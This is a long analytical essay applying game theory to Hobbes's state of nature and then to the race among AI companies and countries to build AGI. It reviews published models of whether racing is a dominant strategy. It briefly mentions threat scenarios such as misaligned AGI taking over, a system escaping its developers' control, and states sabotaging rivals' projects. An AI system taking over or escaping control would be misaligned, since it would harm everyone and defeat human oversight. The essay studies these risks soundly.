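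### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn try to show that war would break out even if nobody enjoyed conquest. Their model starts with sums of money, which stand for anything people might fight over. Two neighbours get $2 each if they both hold back and $1 each if they both attack. If only one attacks, he gets $3 and the other gets nothing. The sums are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but they become payoffs only once Schaefer and Sohn add what people care about.

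Modest people in this model dislike inequality, whether they are ahead or behind. Someone who gets x dollars while his neighbour gets y values the outcome at

x − m|x − y|,

where m is zero or more and measures how modest he is. (Dominating people have a negative m. Schaefer and Sohn adjust the formula for them, so that they enjoy being ahead but still hate being behind.) Attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 3 − 3m, and mutual restraint is worth 2. T therefore exceeds R for anyone whose m is below one third, and R exceeds T for anyone whose m is above it. Holding back while the neighbour attacks is worth −3m, which is always less than the 1 from fighting back, so P exceeds S for everyone.

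People know their own m but not their neighbour's. Someone with an m above one third holds back only if the chance that his neighbour will do so is greater than

(1 + 3m) / 6m.

The required chance is five sixths for a person whose m is one half, and two thirds for a person whose m is 1. However modest people are, they require a chance greater than one half.

Suppose m ranges evenly from 0.2 to 1 across the population, and everyone knows this. Suppose also that everyone reasons correctly, knows that the others do, knows that the others know it, and so on. They can then work out in three steps that peace is impossible.

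| Step | Who must attack | Largest share that could still hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with m below 1/3, who attack whatever others do | 83% |
| 2 | People with m below 1/2, who require more than 83% to hold back | 62.5% |
| 3 | Everyone else, since even the most modest require more than 66% | 0% |

This can happen before anyone has met an attacker, or met anyone at all, because people can go through all three steps in advance. Peace fails because people are uncertain about their neighbours. If they could see each other's m, any two people who both had an m above one third could hold back safely, and about 69 per cent of all pairs would meet that condition.

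The process takes longer if fewer people attack regardless. When m starts at 0.3 instead of 0.2, fewer than 5 per cent do, and trust disappears after six steps. Schaefer and Sohn prove that war remains the only equilibrium however small this group is, as long as m is spread evenly up to 1. If nobody attacks regardless, general peace becomes an equilibrium again. Schaefer and Sohn compare the process to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who cannot recognize bad cars will not pay enough for good ones.

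The result depends heavily on how modest the rest of the population is. Suppose that m ranges evenly from 0.2 to 2 instead. About 7 per cent of people now attack whatever others do, and some of the less modest attack in response. But the process stops once everyone with an m below one half is attacking. They make up a sixth of the population, and the five sixths who still hold back are enough for everyone with a higher m to keep doing so. General war is still an equilibrium, but no longer the only one. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that trust may not unravel completely in some populations, and say that their result requires, roughly, that people are "not too altruistic".

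It also requires people who cannot tell whether a neighbour is dangerous to know exactly how modesty is distributed among them, and to trust everyone else's reasoning at every step. Vanderschraaf considers such an assumption about shared rationality unrealistic in anarchy. Schaefer and Sohn accept it because they want to reconstruct a deductive argument.

The model still needs people for whom attacking is dominant. In the example, these are people with an m between 0.2 and one third. They take no pleasure in conquest, but they would rob a peaceful neighbour because the extra dollar matters more to them than the inequality. Schaefer and Sohn call them "marginally modest", but it is hard to see them as the people Hobbes says would be glad to live within modest bounds, because Schaefer and Sohn themselves interpret those people as holding back whenever their neighbour does. Schaefer and Sohn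 concede that if a dominator is anyone who always attacks, only Moehler's model has no dominators, and that model leaves peace possible. Hobbes's argument therefore does not need T > R to hold for most people, but in Chung's model and in Schaefer and Sohn's, war becomes the only equilibrium because T > R holds for at least a few.

### Fights over what both need to survive

Eggers traces the fear to encounters between people who will starve unless they get the same food. A person who takes the food unopposed is certain to survive (T), and a person who fights for it has a chance (P). A person who gives it up dies, whether or not the other does the same (R and S). Need alone therefore makes attacking dominant, so the explanation would work even if everyone were modest. Mutual restraint is worse for both than a fight, so the game is close to deadlock, except that R and S are equal.

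Eggers's label "zero-sum" is accurate only because he rules out holding back, which he argues would mean choosing certain death, something Hobbes's people cannot do. If they could, both might hold back, and then both would lose. The label matters less than the fact that no agreement between them could save both.

He contrasts these encounters with contests over things that people want but can live without. He thinks a modest person would take such a thing if nobody objected, but would rather give it up than fight, which is the preference ranking in the game of chicken. Dominating people would rather fight than give way, so fighting breaks out only when two of them meet. On this account, competition for necessities is what first draws modest people into violence.

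Eggers argues that once people know they might face such a contest, they will try to build up goods and power in advance, and will attack even neighbours who seem peaceful. The fighting then discourages farming, which makes food scarcer and the contests more common. As a result, modest people come to treat attack as if it were a dominant strategy.

This account is weak where it moves from the fear of a future famine to an attack on a peaceful neighbour today. A person who fears hunger could instead store more grain or plant more land. Whether attacking is the better protection depends on how likely a famine is and how dangerous the attack would be, and Hobbes says little about either.

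### What a common power would have to do

How much a common power has to change depends on the reading. In the running prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0), an authority's penalty for attacking must exceed T − R = 1 to make mutual restraint an equilibrium, and P − S = 2 to make restraint dominant.

Among modest people (T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0), mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without a penalty for attacking. The table shows how confident a player must be that the neighbour will hold back before it is best to hold back too.

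| Penalty for attacking | Player in the prisoner's dilemma | Modest player |
|---|---|---|
| None | Attacks however confident | More than 67% |
| 0.5 | Attacks however confident | More than 50% |
| 1.5 | More than 50% | More than 17% |
| Above 2 | Holds back without any confidence | Holds back without any confidence |

The last row is the same for both players because it depends only on P − S, which swapping T and R does not change. If the authority wants people to hold back without trusting anyone, it has to punish modest people as severely as the rest. The figures assume that it catches every attacker. If it catches only one in four, the penalties must be four times as large, above 4 for mutual restraint to be an equilibrium and above 8 for restraint to be dominant.

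On the assurance reading, a common power might not need to punish anyone if people had credible knowledge of each other's intentions. A modest person who is more than two thirds sure that his neighbour will hold back has reason enough to hold back himself. The knowledge has to be of what the neighbour will do, because two people who each know that the other is modest may still fight if each expects an attack. Promises are a poor source of such knowledge when some people are dominating, because a dominating person would make the same promise in the hope of finding his victim unprepared.

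Chung draws a similar political conclusion about John Locke's state of nature. *Locke’s state of nature and its epistemic deficit* traces war there mainly to problems of knowledge, such as doubt about whether other people will help to enforce the law of nature. It suggests that an "ultra-ultra-minimal state", which only solved these problems, might have a role. If war in Hobbes's natural condition also came mainly from problems of knowledge, his case for an absolute sovereign would be much weaker.

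But neither knowledge nor enforcement is always enough alone. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, find that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when two states negotiating a settlement have different information about the balance of power. Even if the states could write and enforce any contract, the best bargaining strategy might still involve a calculated risk of war. Weak enforcement adds to the danger, because either side may break the treaty when it sees an advantage.

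In Eggers's example of starving neighbours, no penalty can deter a person who will certainly die if he does not attack, and knowing the other's intentions does not provide enough food for both. Eggers argues that a sovereign helps by making these encounters rarer. When the state protects farmers from robbery, they have a reason to grow more food, and the state can also distribute it better.

In a mixed population, if people knew who was modest and who was dominating, modest people could keep the peace with one another, but they would attack neighbours they knew to be dominating. A common power would still have to deter dominating people by force. If their payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma used as the running example, a penalty above 1 would be enough to make them willing to hold back when their neighbour is peaceful. Modest people would also have to know about the penalty and believe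 in it, or they would go on attacking out of fear.

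## The claim that racing dominates, and the models said to show it

The usual short answer to why AI developers do not slow down is "If we stop, they will build it." *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher who rejects the argument, notes that "they" can be a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a country, usually China. People who make the argument say they would like everyone to stop, but that stopping alone would only leave the technology to someone else. The technology is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work, or superintelligence, which would be far better than people at nearly all mental tasks.

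By itself, the slogan is a prediction about rivals. A developer who is certain that a rival will race needs only P > S as a reason to race, and like Hobbes's modest person, he may still prefer restraint if others show it. The claim that racing dominates adds that he would race even if he were sure everyone else had stopped.

### How proponents make the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of the argument as it applies to countries in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a coalition twenty or thirty years ahead in technology destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost 292 of its own soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to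 three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner argues that China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it stood to gain. He thinks either side could break out of an agreement too easily. Each would have an incentive to race ahead and would fear that the other might do the same. The incentive amounts to T > R and the fear to P > S. He also thinks the risks are greatest in a close race, which suggests that R > P.

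All three conditions of the prisoner's dilemma are therefore present, but the case for T > R rests mainly on the size of the prize. He wants the United States to build a lead so that it can "cash in" part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. If the lead were only two months, he expects that the country would race "no holds barred". The best speed therefore depends on how close the rival is. He recommends getting ahead whatever China does, which is different from neglecting safety.

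Others rely more openly on fear. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. In the foreword to his government's AI plan of July 2025, Donald Trump wrote that America's competitors were already racing and that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative, in a sentence quoted in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Without the claim about competitors, he might sound like one of Hobbes's dominating persons, for whom T > R needs no further explanation.

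In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions behind the view that an actor, most often the US government, should race. Three of these are that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that some other actor is racing or probably will. They write that there would be no urgent need to race if countries such as China were not planning to build AGI quickly. On their account, the argument for racing depends on what rivals do, so it is not an argument that racing is a dominant strategy.

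Companies that make the argument often wish someone would intervene. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that a burst of progress had set off a debate inside OpenAI about how far and how fast the race could safely go. A company that wants everyone slowed down, itself included, prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. This preference rules out deadlock, but it doesn't settle whether the company would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same.

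### Hobbes's terms applied to AI

In You on AI's *Thomas Hobbes vs Andy Clark on AI*, an invented conversation, Hobbes calls the AI race a state of nature because no common power stands over the companies and countries in it. He says the builders are driven by diffidence rather than greed, and reluctantly accepts that the cure is a single sovereign over the technology. The dialogue isn't evidence about real developers. But if its Hobbes is right about their motives, they are modest people who would stop if they could trust one another, so racing is not their dominant strategy.

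*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) applies Hobbes to AI differently, by comparing people in the state of nature with computer programs that learn to act alongside one another. It treats rational self-interest as the programs' only motive. Since the players are the programs, the comparison does not help decide whether the companies that build them have to race.

If the players are developers, the terms correspond roughly as follows.

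| Hobbes | AI |
|---|---|
| People with no government | Countries, or companies |
| Attacking first | Racing to build the most powerful system |
| Holding back | Slowing down for safety, or not building at all |
| Mastering others until nobody is a threat | Gaining a decisive strategic advantage |
| A common power | For companies, a national government; for countries, some body able to enforce a treaty |

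*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". Hobbes's anticipating man seeks something close to this. Hobbes's rough equality also has a counterpart, since a country that has fallen behind might steal its rival's best model.

"Holding back" is harder to translate, because it can mean either building at a slower, safer pace or stopping. Even if racing beats building slowly, it may not beat an agreement under which nobody builds. Some models of the race include only the slower pace, so their R, the payoff when both sides hold back, includes the chance that the rival will win.

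Building a system is also not an attack. Hobbes's invader harms his victims by invading, whereas a developer that finishes first has not yet harmed its rivals, and how they fare depends on what it does next. Sabotage is a closer match for attacking first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states might deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival that tries. The attacker would then be the country that had fallen behind, and it would attack out of anticipation in Hobbes's sense.

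In a 2026 post that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that for those who fear AGI, making it and "firing" it are the same action. The essay replies by comparing two nuclear games. In its example, building weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and if only one country has them, it can take 2 from the other. The payoffs are then 1 for building alone, 0 for mutual restraint, −1 for mutual building and −2 for being the only one not to build, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

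Using the weapons is a different game, an assurance game. A country that strikes a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and gets −2, while peace is worth 0. If both strike, each gets −4, and a country that holds back while the other strikes gets −5. So if making AGI is like firing a weapon, it does not follow that making it is dominant. Ash answers that a country which loses the race to AGI cannot retaliate, so nothing deters the winner. But the essay argues that a large enough risk of the builder losing control of its own system also lowers T.

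That risk has no equivalent in chapter 13 of *Leviathan*. Hobbes's invader is in danger only from other people, whereas a developer could be ruined by its own success even if every rival had held back. *Keep the Future Human*, in its chapter on the race (2023), makes the related point that countries which feel forced to race assume, without saying so, that whoever builds AGI will control it. A loss of control could also harm rivals who had been careful. The risk therefore lowers T, P and S but not R, so it counts directly against T > R. Its effect on P > S is less clear, because a developer that holds back may still suffer from a disaster its rival causes.

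### Teams that choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Racing harder means choosing a lower s. No team can drop out, and somebody always builds the AI.

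A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues set aside values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Because the scale runs from disaster to success, e also measures how bad losing is compared with disaster. Suppose a team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at −1 and a disaster at −9. A rival's success is then 2 points worse than its own, out of the 10 points between success and disaster, so e is 0.2. If the team thought a rival's success was as bad as a disaster, e would be 1.

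In the simplest version, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If all choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises this chance by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, because the AI has the same chance s of succeeding whoever builds it. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

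s = µ / (en).

When µ is at least en, this formula gives a value of 1 or more, and all teams choose complete safety. Two teams with µ = 0.5 and e = 1 choose s = 0.25, so there is a 75 per cent chance of disaster. If e is 0.2 instead, they choose complete safety. The risk therefore depends partly on how much worse disaster is for the teams than losing.

These choices form a Nash equilibrium, but none of them is dominant. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, a team's best reply to a rival that takes no precautions is an s of about 0.33. The best reply rises to 0.5 if the rival chooses 0.5, and to about 0.82 if the rival takes every precaution. A team does best to be more careful when its rival is more careful, but not to take every precaution, even if its rival does.

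Suppose the same two teams can only choose between complete safety (restraint) and one lower level (racing). Which game they are playing then depends on how low that level is.

| Safety level when racing | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.32 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | Assurance game |

A developer gains by skipping a few safety precautions, whatever its rival does. But it does not gain by skipping half of them against a careful rival, because its better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater risk that the winning AI will fail. Anyone who claims that racing dominates therefore has to specify how much safety the racer gives up.

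Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows any capability, and about 67 per cent if each team knows either its own capability or everyone's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team always wins and sets its safety at its lead divided by e, up to complete safety. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of only 0.2. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a long lead leaves room for safety. It also means that even in this model of a race, the leader does not race as hard as it can.

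The model is useful for studying how much a race would reduce safety, but Armstrong and colleagues assume the race from the start. In their model, the first AI will be very powerful, every team competes to build it, and a team can gain speed by giving up safety.

### Safe and unsafe developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) gave developers two choices. A SAFE developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and works at a higher speed, v. A SAFE developer needs W rounds to reach what Han and colleagues call AI supremacy, and an UNSAFE one needs W/v. Developers earn a small benefit for leading in each round and a large prize, B, for finishing first, which they share if they finish together. With probability p, an UNSAFE developer suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. Monitors may also catch it, and it then earns nothing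 in that round.

Han and colleagues used this model because they could not easily get data on the real race. They simulated a population in which developers tend to copy those who do better, to see which conduct became common. When supremacy is near and the final prize far outweighs the benefits along the way, they found two thresholds for p. Developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p > 1 − 1/v, but safe conduct spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between them, developers face a dilemma in which safety would benefit them all but unsafe conduct takes over.

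They write that unsafe developers "dominate" the population, but this is a statement about what spreads by copying. It does not mean that being unsafe is best whatever the other developer does. The difference shows up in the four payoffs. If one counts only the final prize and averages it over the rounds the race lasts, so that a quick win is worth more, the payoffs in units of B/W are

T = v(1 − p), R = 1/2, P = v(1 − p)/2 and S = 0.

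These payoffs reproduce both thresholds. R exceeds P when p > 1 − 1/v. Unsafe conduct spreads when T + P exceeds R + S, meaning it is the better choice against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. For unsafe conduct to be dominant, T must also exceed R, which happens only when p < 1 − 1/(2v), a threshold of about 67 per cent at v = 1.5.

| Risk of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Conduct that spreads |
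|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0 | Assurance game | Safe |

At a risk of 70 per cent, each developer does best by being safe if the other is safe, yet unsafe conduct still takes over. Part of the dilemma Han and colleagues found is therefore a problem of trust, much like the one among Hobbes's modest people.

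Racing does turn out to be dominant in this model, but only for some speeds and levels of risk. The result also depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize, which leaves a careful developer with almost nothing against a reckless one and so makes P > S at nearly every level of risk. When supremacy is many rounds away, the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, and safe developers outperform unsafe ones at the 60 per cent risk that produces a prisoner's dilemma in the short race.

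Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would be a mistake in the first row, because developers are better off when all of them are unsafe. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. People outside the industry, who might suffer from its accidents and win no prize, could reasonably disagree.

### Two countries and one AGI

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organization, models a race between two countries. In the one-shot version, each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI, and it receives a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the country that stays at baseline builds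 it with probability x, which is less than a half. Accelerated development by either country reduces both countries’ payoffs by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

Calling acceleration "racing" and baseline development "restraint" gives these expected payoffs:

- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is what a country gains by improving its odds of being first, and c is what it risks. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is greater than c. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

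For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, a country that accelerates against one at baseline raises its expected prize by 2.

| Shared cost, c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Assurance game |

The difference between P and S is 2 in both rows, and would be 2 for any value of c, because both countries lose the full c if either one accelerates. A country whose rival accelerates will lose c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its chance of winning. P > S follows from the assumptions that being first is better than being second and that acceleration helps a country finish first. R > P follows from the assumption that c is positive.

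Abraham and colleagues list the fixed cost, c, among the model's limitations and say that the game could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one. They also dismiss the game of chicken as unrealistic because it would require, for instance, that acceleration bring a net benefit to society. That requirement holds only if c is fixed. If a second accelerating country added more to the cost than it gained in the race, restraint would be the better reply to acceleration, and chicken would be possible without a net benefit to society.

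The model therefore leaves only T > R open. Abraham and colleagues treat A, B, x and c as unknowns, and conclude only that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both believe that the advantage of being first outweighs the risk. The paper's title names one of the two games that the model can produce.

Because someone is certain to build AGI in this model, two countries that both show restraint are still competing, and each has a 50 per cent chance of losing. If losing would be a disaster, R, the payoff for mutual restraint, already includes that risk. This makes acceleration more tempting than it might be under an agreement that nobody would build AGI. The matrix doesn't include such an agreement, so the model cannot show that a country would gain by breaking one.

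In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) starts his model of the United States and China with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Sabotage is closer than accelerated development to attacking first in Hobbes. But a prisoner's dilemma has a dominant strategy by definition, so support for the claim of dominance has to come from evidence that the payoffs really are in that order.

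Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. Finally, he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Like Abraham and colleagues, he finds less reason for rivalry once the danger to the players themselves is large enough to matter.

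In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development while acknowledging that AGI could cause a catastrophe. Standard theories of investment predict that investors will wait when a project is very uncertain. Tan instead uses a pre-emption game, in which countries choose when to move and one may move early to keep the other from getting there first. This may be a good explanation, but because Tan designed the model to account for the acceleration, the acceleration is weak evidence that the model's payoffs are right.

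### From countries to companies

A model of countries cannot simply be relabelled as a model of companies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes companies, which compete for the commercial value of the most capable systems, from countries, which compete for military supremacy. Losing might leave a country dominated by a hostile power. It might bankrupt a company, but the staff and shareholders would normally survive and could use the winner's products. The arguments from conquest that make A − B so large between countries therefore mostly don't apply to two companies in the same country, where a large A − B would have to come from commercial gain.

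Companies might also be unable to use a decisive advantage. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that a winning company would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which would mean gaining control of every government on Earth, and doubts that governments would let it. If the paper is right, T for a company is lower than talk of world domination implies. But a company would suffer only part of the harm from most accidents, with the rest falling on customers and the public. Its c may therefore be much smaller than society's, except in a disaster large enough to kill the people who ran the company. A smaller c makes T > R easier to satisfy.

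The number of players also differs, since Abraham and colleagues model two countries, whereas several companies compete to build the most capable AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when µ = 1, e = 1 and no team has information about capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety falls from 0.5 with two teams to 0.2 with five. An agreement between the two leading companies would also be worth less if a third could overtake them.

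Companies, unlike countries, are already subject to a common power, and this difference would have mattered most to Hobbes. A government can fine a company and its domestic competitors for taking risks, require them to test their models, or shut them down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that his company was publishing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models (the most capable ones). Two countries could not send such a proposal to anyone and expect it to bind them both. Hobbes's description of kings as gladiators may fit the United States and China, but two companies in California are more like subjects working within a king's borders, although their government has not yet decided what to forbid.

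Models of countries often assume this common power. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices and can always speed up by moving resources away from safety. A government with that control could also slow its companies down, so competition among the companies would not force the country to race. Without that control, the country is not choosing a strategy, and its government's payoffs cannot explain what its companies do.

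The word "they" in "they will build it" doesn't make this difference clear. An American company that slows down while its American competitors carry on does not give China the lead. China might gain if all the American companies slowed down together, but then the government that made them slow down would be making the choice, and its ranking of the four outcomes would be the one that mattered.

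## Whether racing pays when rivals hold back

A developer whose rivals have all stopped cannot claim that someone else will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It needs another reason to continue, such as the money, power or medical advances it expects from success. It also has to consider the risk that its own system will cause a catastrophe. T exceeds R only if the gain it expects is larger than the loss it risks.

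### The highest risk worth taking alone

The essay that compared building nuclear weapons with using them also models this choice for AI. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing changes and both get a payoff of 0. If only one builds, it either keeps control of its system and wins, or loses control and causes a catastrophe that is equally bad for both. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters.

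Let p be the probability that the first system causes a catastrophe, W the winner's gain, L the loser's payoff and D the size of the loss in a catastrophe. The payoffs are then:

- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD
- S = (1 − p)L − pD

Racing alone beats mutual restraint when T is above 0, so (1 − p)W must be greater than pD. Solving for p gives

p < W / (W + D).

If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a catastrophe −9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

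| Risk of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Assurance game |

If the risk is 20 per cent, a side that builds alone has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 9, so on average it loses 1.

The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who thought that an agreement not to build would make sense only if the risk were well above 50 per cent. In this model, he would be right if a catastrophe were only as bad as winning is good (D = W). If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. The essay treats a ratio of nine as conservative and 99 as plausible, but the ratio is a value judgement that can't be derived from any model. It also depends on what people expect to happen if nobody builds. Someone who thinks superintelligence would prevent a nuclear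 war or a pandemic will put W higher than someone who expects the world to carry on safely without it.

### Why the fear of losing does not count, and when it does

The payoff from losing, L, does not appear in the threshold, because a side cannot lose to a rival who isn't building. If L were −50 instead of −1, T at a 20 per cent risk would still be −1 and R would still be 0. People who argue for racing usually stress how bad it would be to lose, especially to China, but that does not affect whether to race when the rival holds back.

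The lower the value a side places on losing, L, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. At a 20 per cent risk, a side with an L of −1 should hold back if it is more than 44 per cent sure that its rival will. With an L of −50, it must be more than 95 per cent sure. Fear of losing can therefore drive both sides to race, as fear of attack does with Hobbes's modest people, but it cannot make racing dominant in this model.

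This result assumes that restraint means nobody builds. Suppose instead that someone always builds, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues, and that restraint only cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 5 per cent and gives each side an even chance of winning. If losing is worth −1, R is −0.45, still better than T, which is −1. If losing is worth −5, R falls to −2.35 while T stays at −1. Racing then dominates and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a pact to slow down may fail even where a pact to stop would hold.

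The model also gives a lone builder the same risk as one in a close race. With no rival nearby, a builder could take its time over safety, much as the leading team does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. If this reduced its risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, T would be 0.5 and it would gain by building. It would be breaking a moratorium without racing in the usual sense. The model therefore makes restraint look more attractive than it may be to a developer who expects to be careful once it is alone. (A second racer may add to the danger as well, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.)

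### Three revisions of a prisoner's dilemma

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the matrix that they think describes the case for racing, then revise it three times. The original matrix has the same four payoffs as the example of Hobbes's neighbours.

| Matrix | T | R | P | S | Reason for the change | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | | Prisoner's dilemma |
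| First revision | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Second revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Winning may not bring a decisive strategic advantage | T and R tie |
| Third revision | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | Assurance game |

Their first revision is based on five catastrophic risks. AGI with the wrong goals might take over, or a small group might use an obedient AGI to dominate everyone else. States might start a war to stop a rival's project. Rapid change might cause repeated disruptions until society collapsed, or competition might lead people to gradually hand over power to machines. Making AI do what its makers intend would remove only the first risk, and racing leaves less time to work out how. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems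 before the next replaces it.

These arguments lead Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum to lower P, which doesn't affect whether T exceeds R. But most of the five risks would also arise if only one side raced, so T should fall too. If T lost one point, as P does, it would equal R after the first revision and fall below R after the second. On this point, their arguments make a stronger case against racing than their matrices do.

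Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second revision. This is true if a dominant strategy must be better whatever the rival does. But racing is still better against a rival who races, and as good as restraint against one who holds back, so a player with any doubt that the rival will hold back should race. The third revision is the first to make restraint the better reply to a rival who holds back.

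That revision raises R from 3 to 5. The cooperation that justifies the increase includes shared safety rules, compliance inspections, and penalties such as economic sanctions. Two countries that merely happened to hold back would have none of these. Hobbes's list of what people lose in war raised the same difficulty. The final matrix is better evidence that countries would gain by keeping a working agreement than that they would hold back without one.

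Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The matrices also leave out the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which would count further against racing.

### Using the racers' own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence attractive also make it too dangerous. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that countries know this, act rationally, and put their own survival first.

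Katzke and Futerman argue that the first assumption requires a very sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, or see what was coming and stop it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate. But a sudden jump would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could overpower the world's armies would be extremely dangerous if it escaped. In terms of the threshold, the conditions that make W large also make p and D large. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they show that T is lower than racers suppose, but not how much lower.

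Rivals who have held back may also respond with force. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the system is finished. Katzke and Futerman think a project could avoid this danger in only three ways. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might think they could still win, which implies a close race with no time to spare for safety. The rivals' spies could reduce the danger by stealing enough to keep their country level, but that would also remove the project's lead.

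The effect on T depends on how rivals respond. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk, T is 0.5. If rivals stop the project without further harm, the builder gets 0, the same as under mutual restraint, so that possibility brings T closer to R but cannot push it below R. But adding a 6 per cent risk of a war as bad as a loss of control would make T negative, and therefore lower than R.

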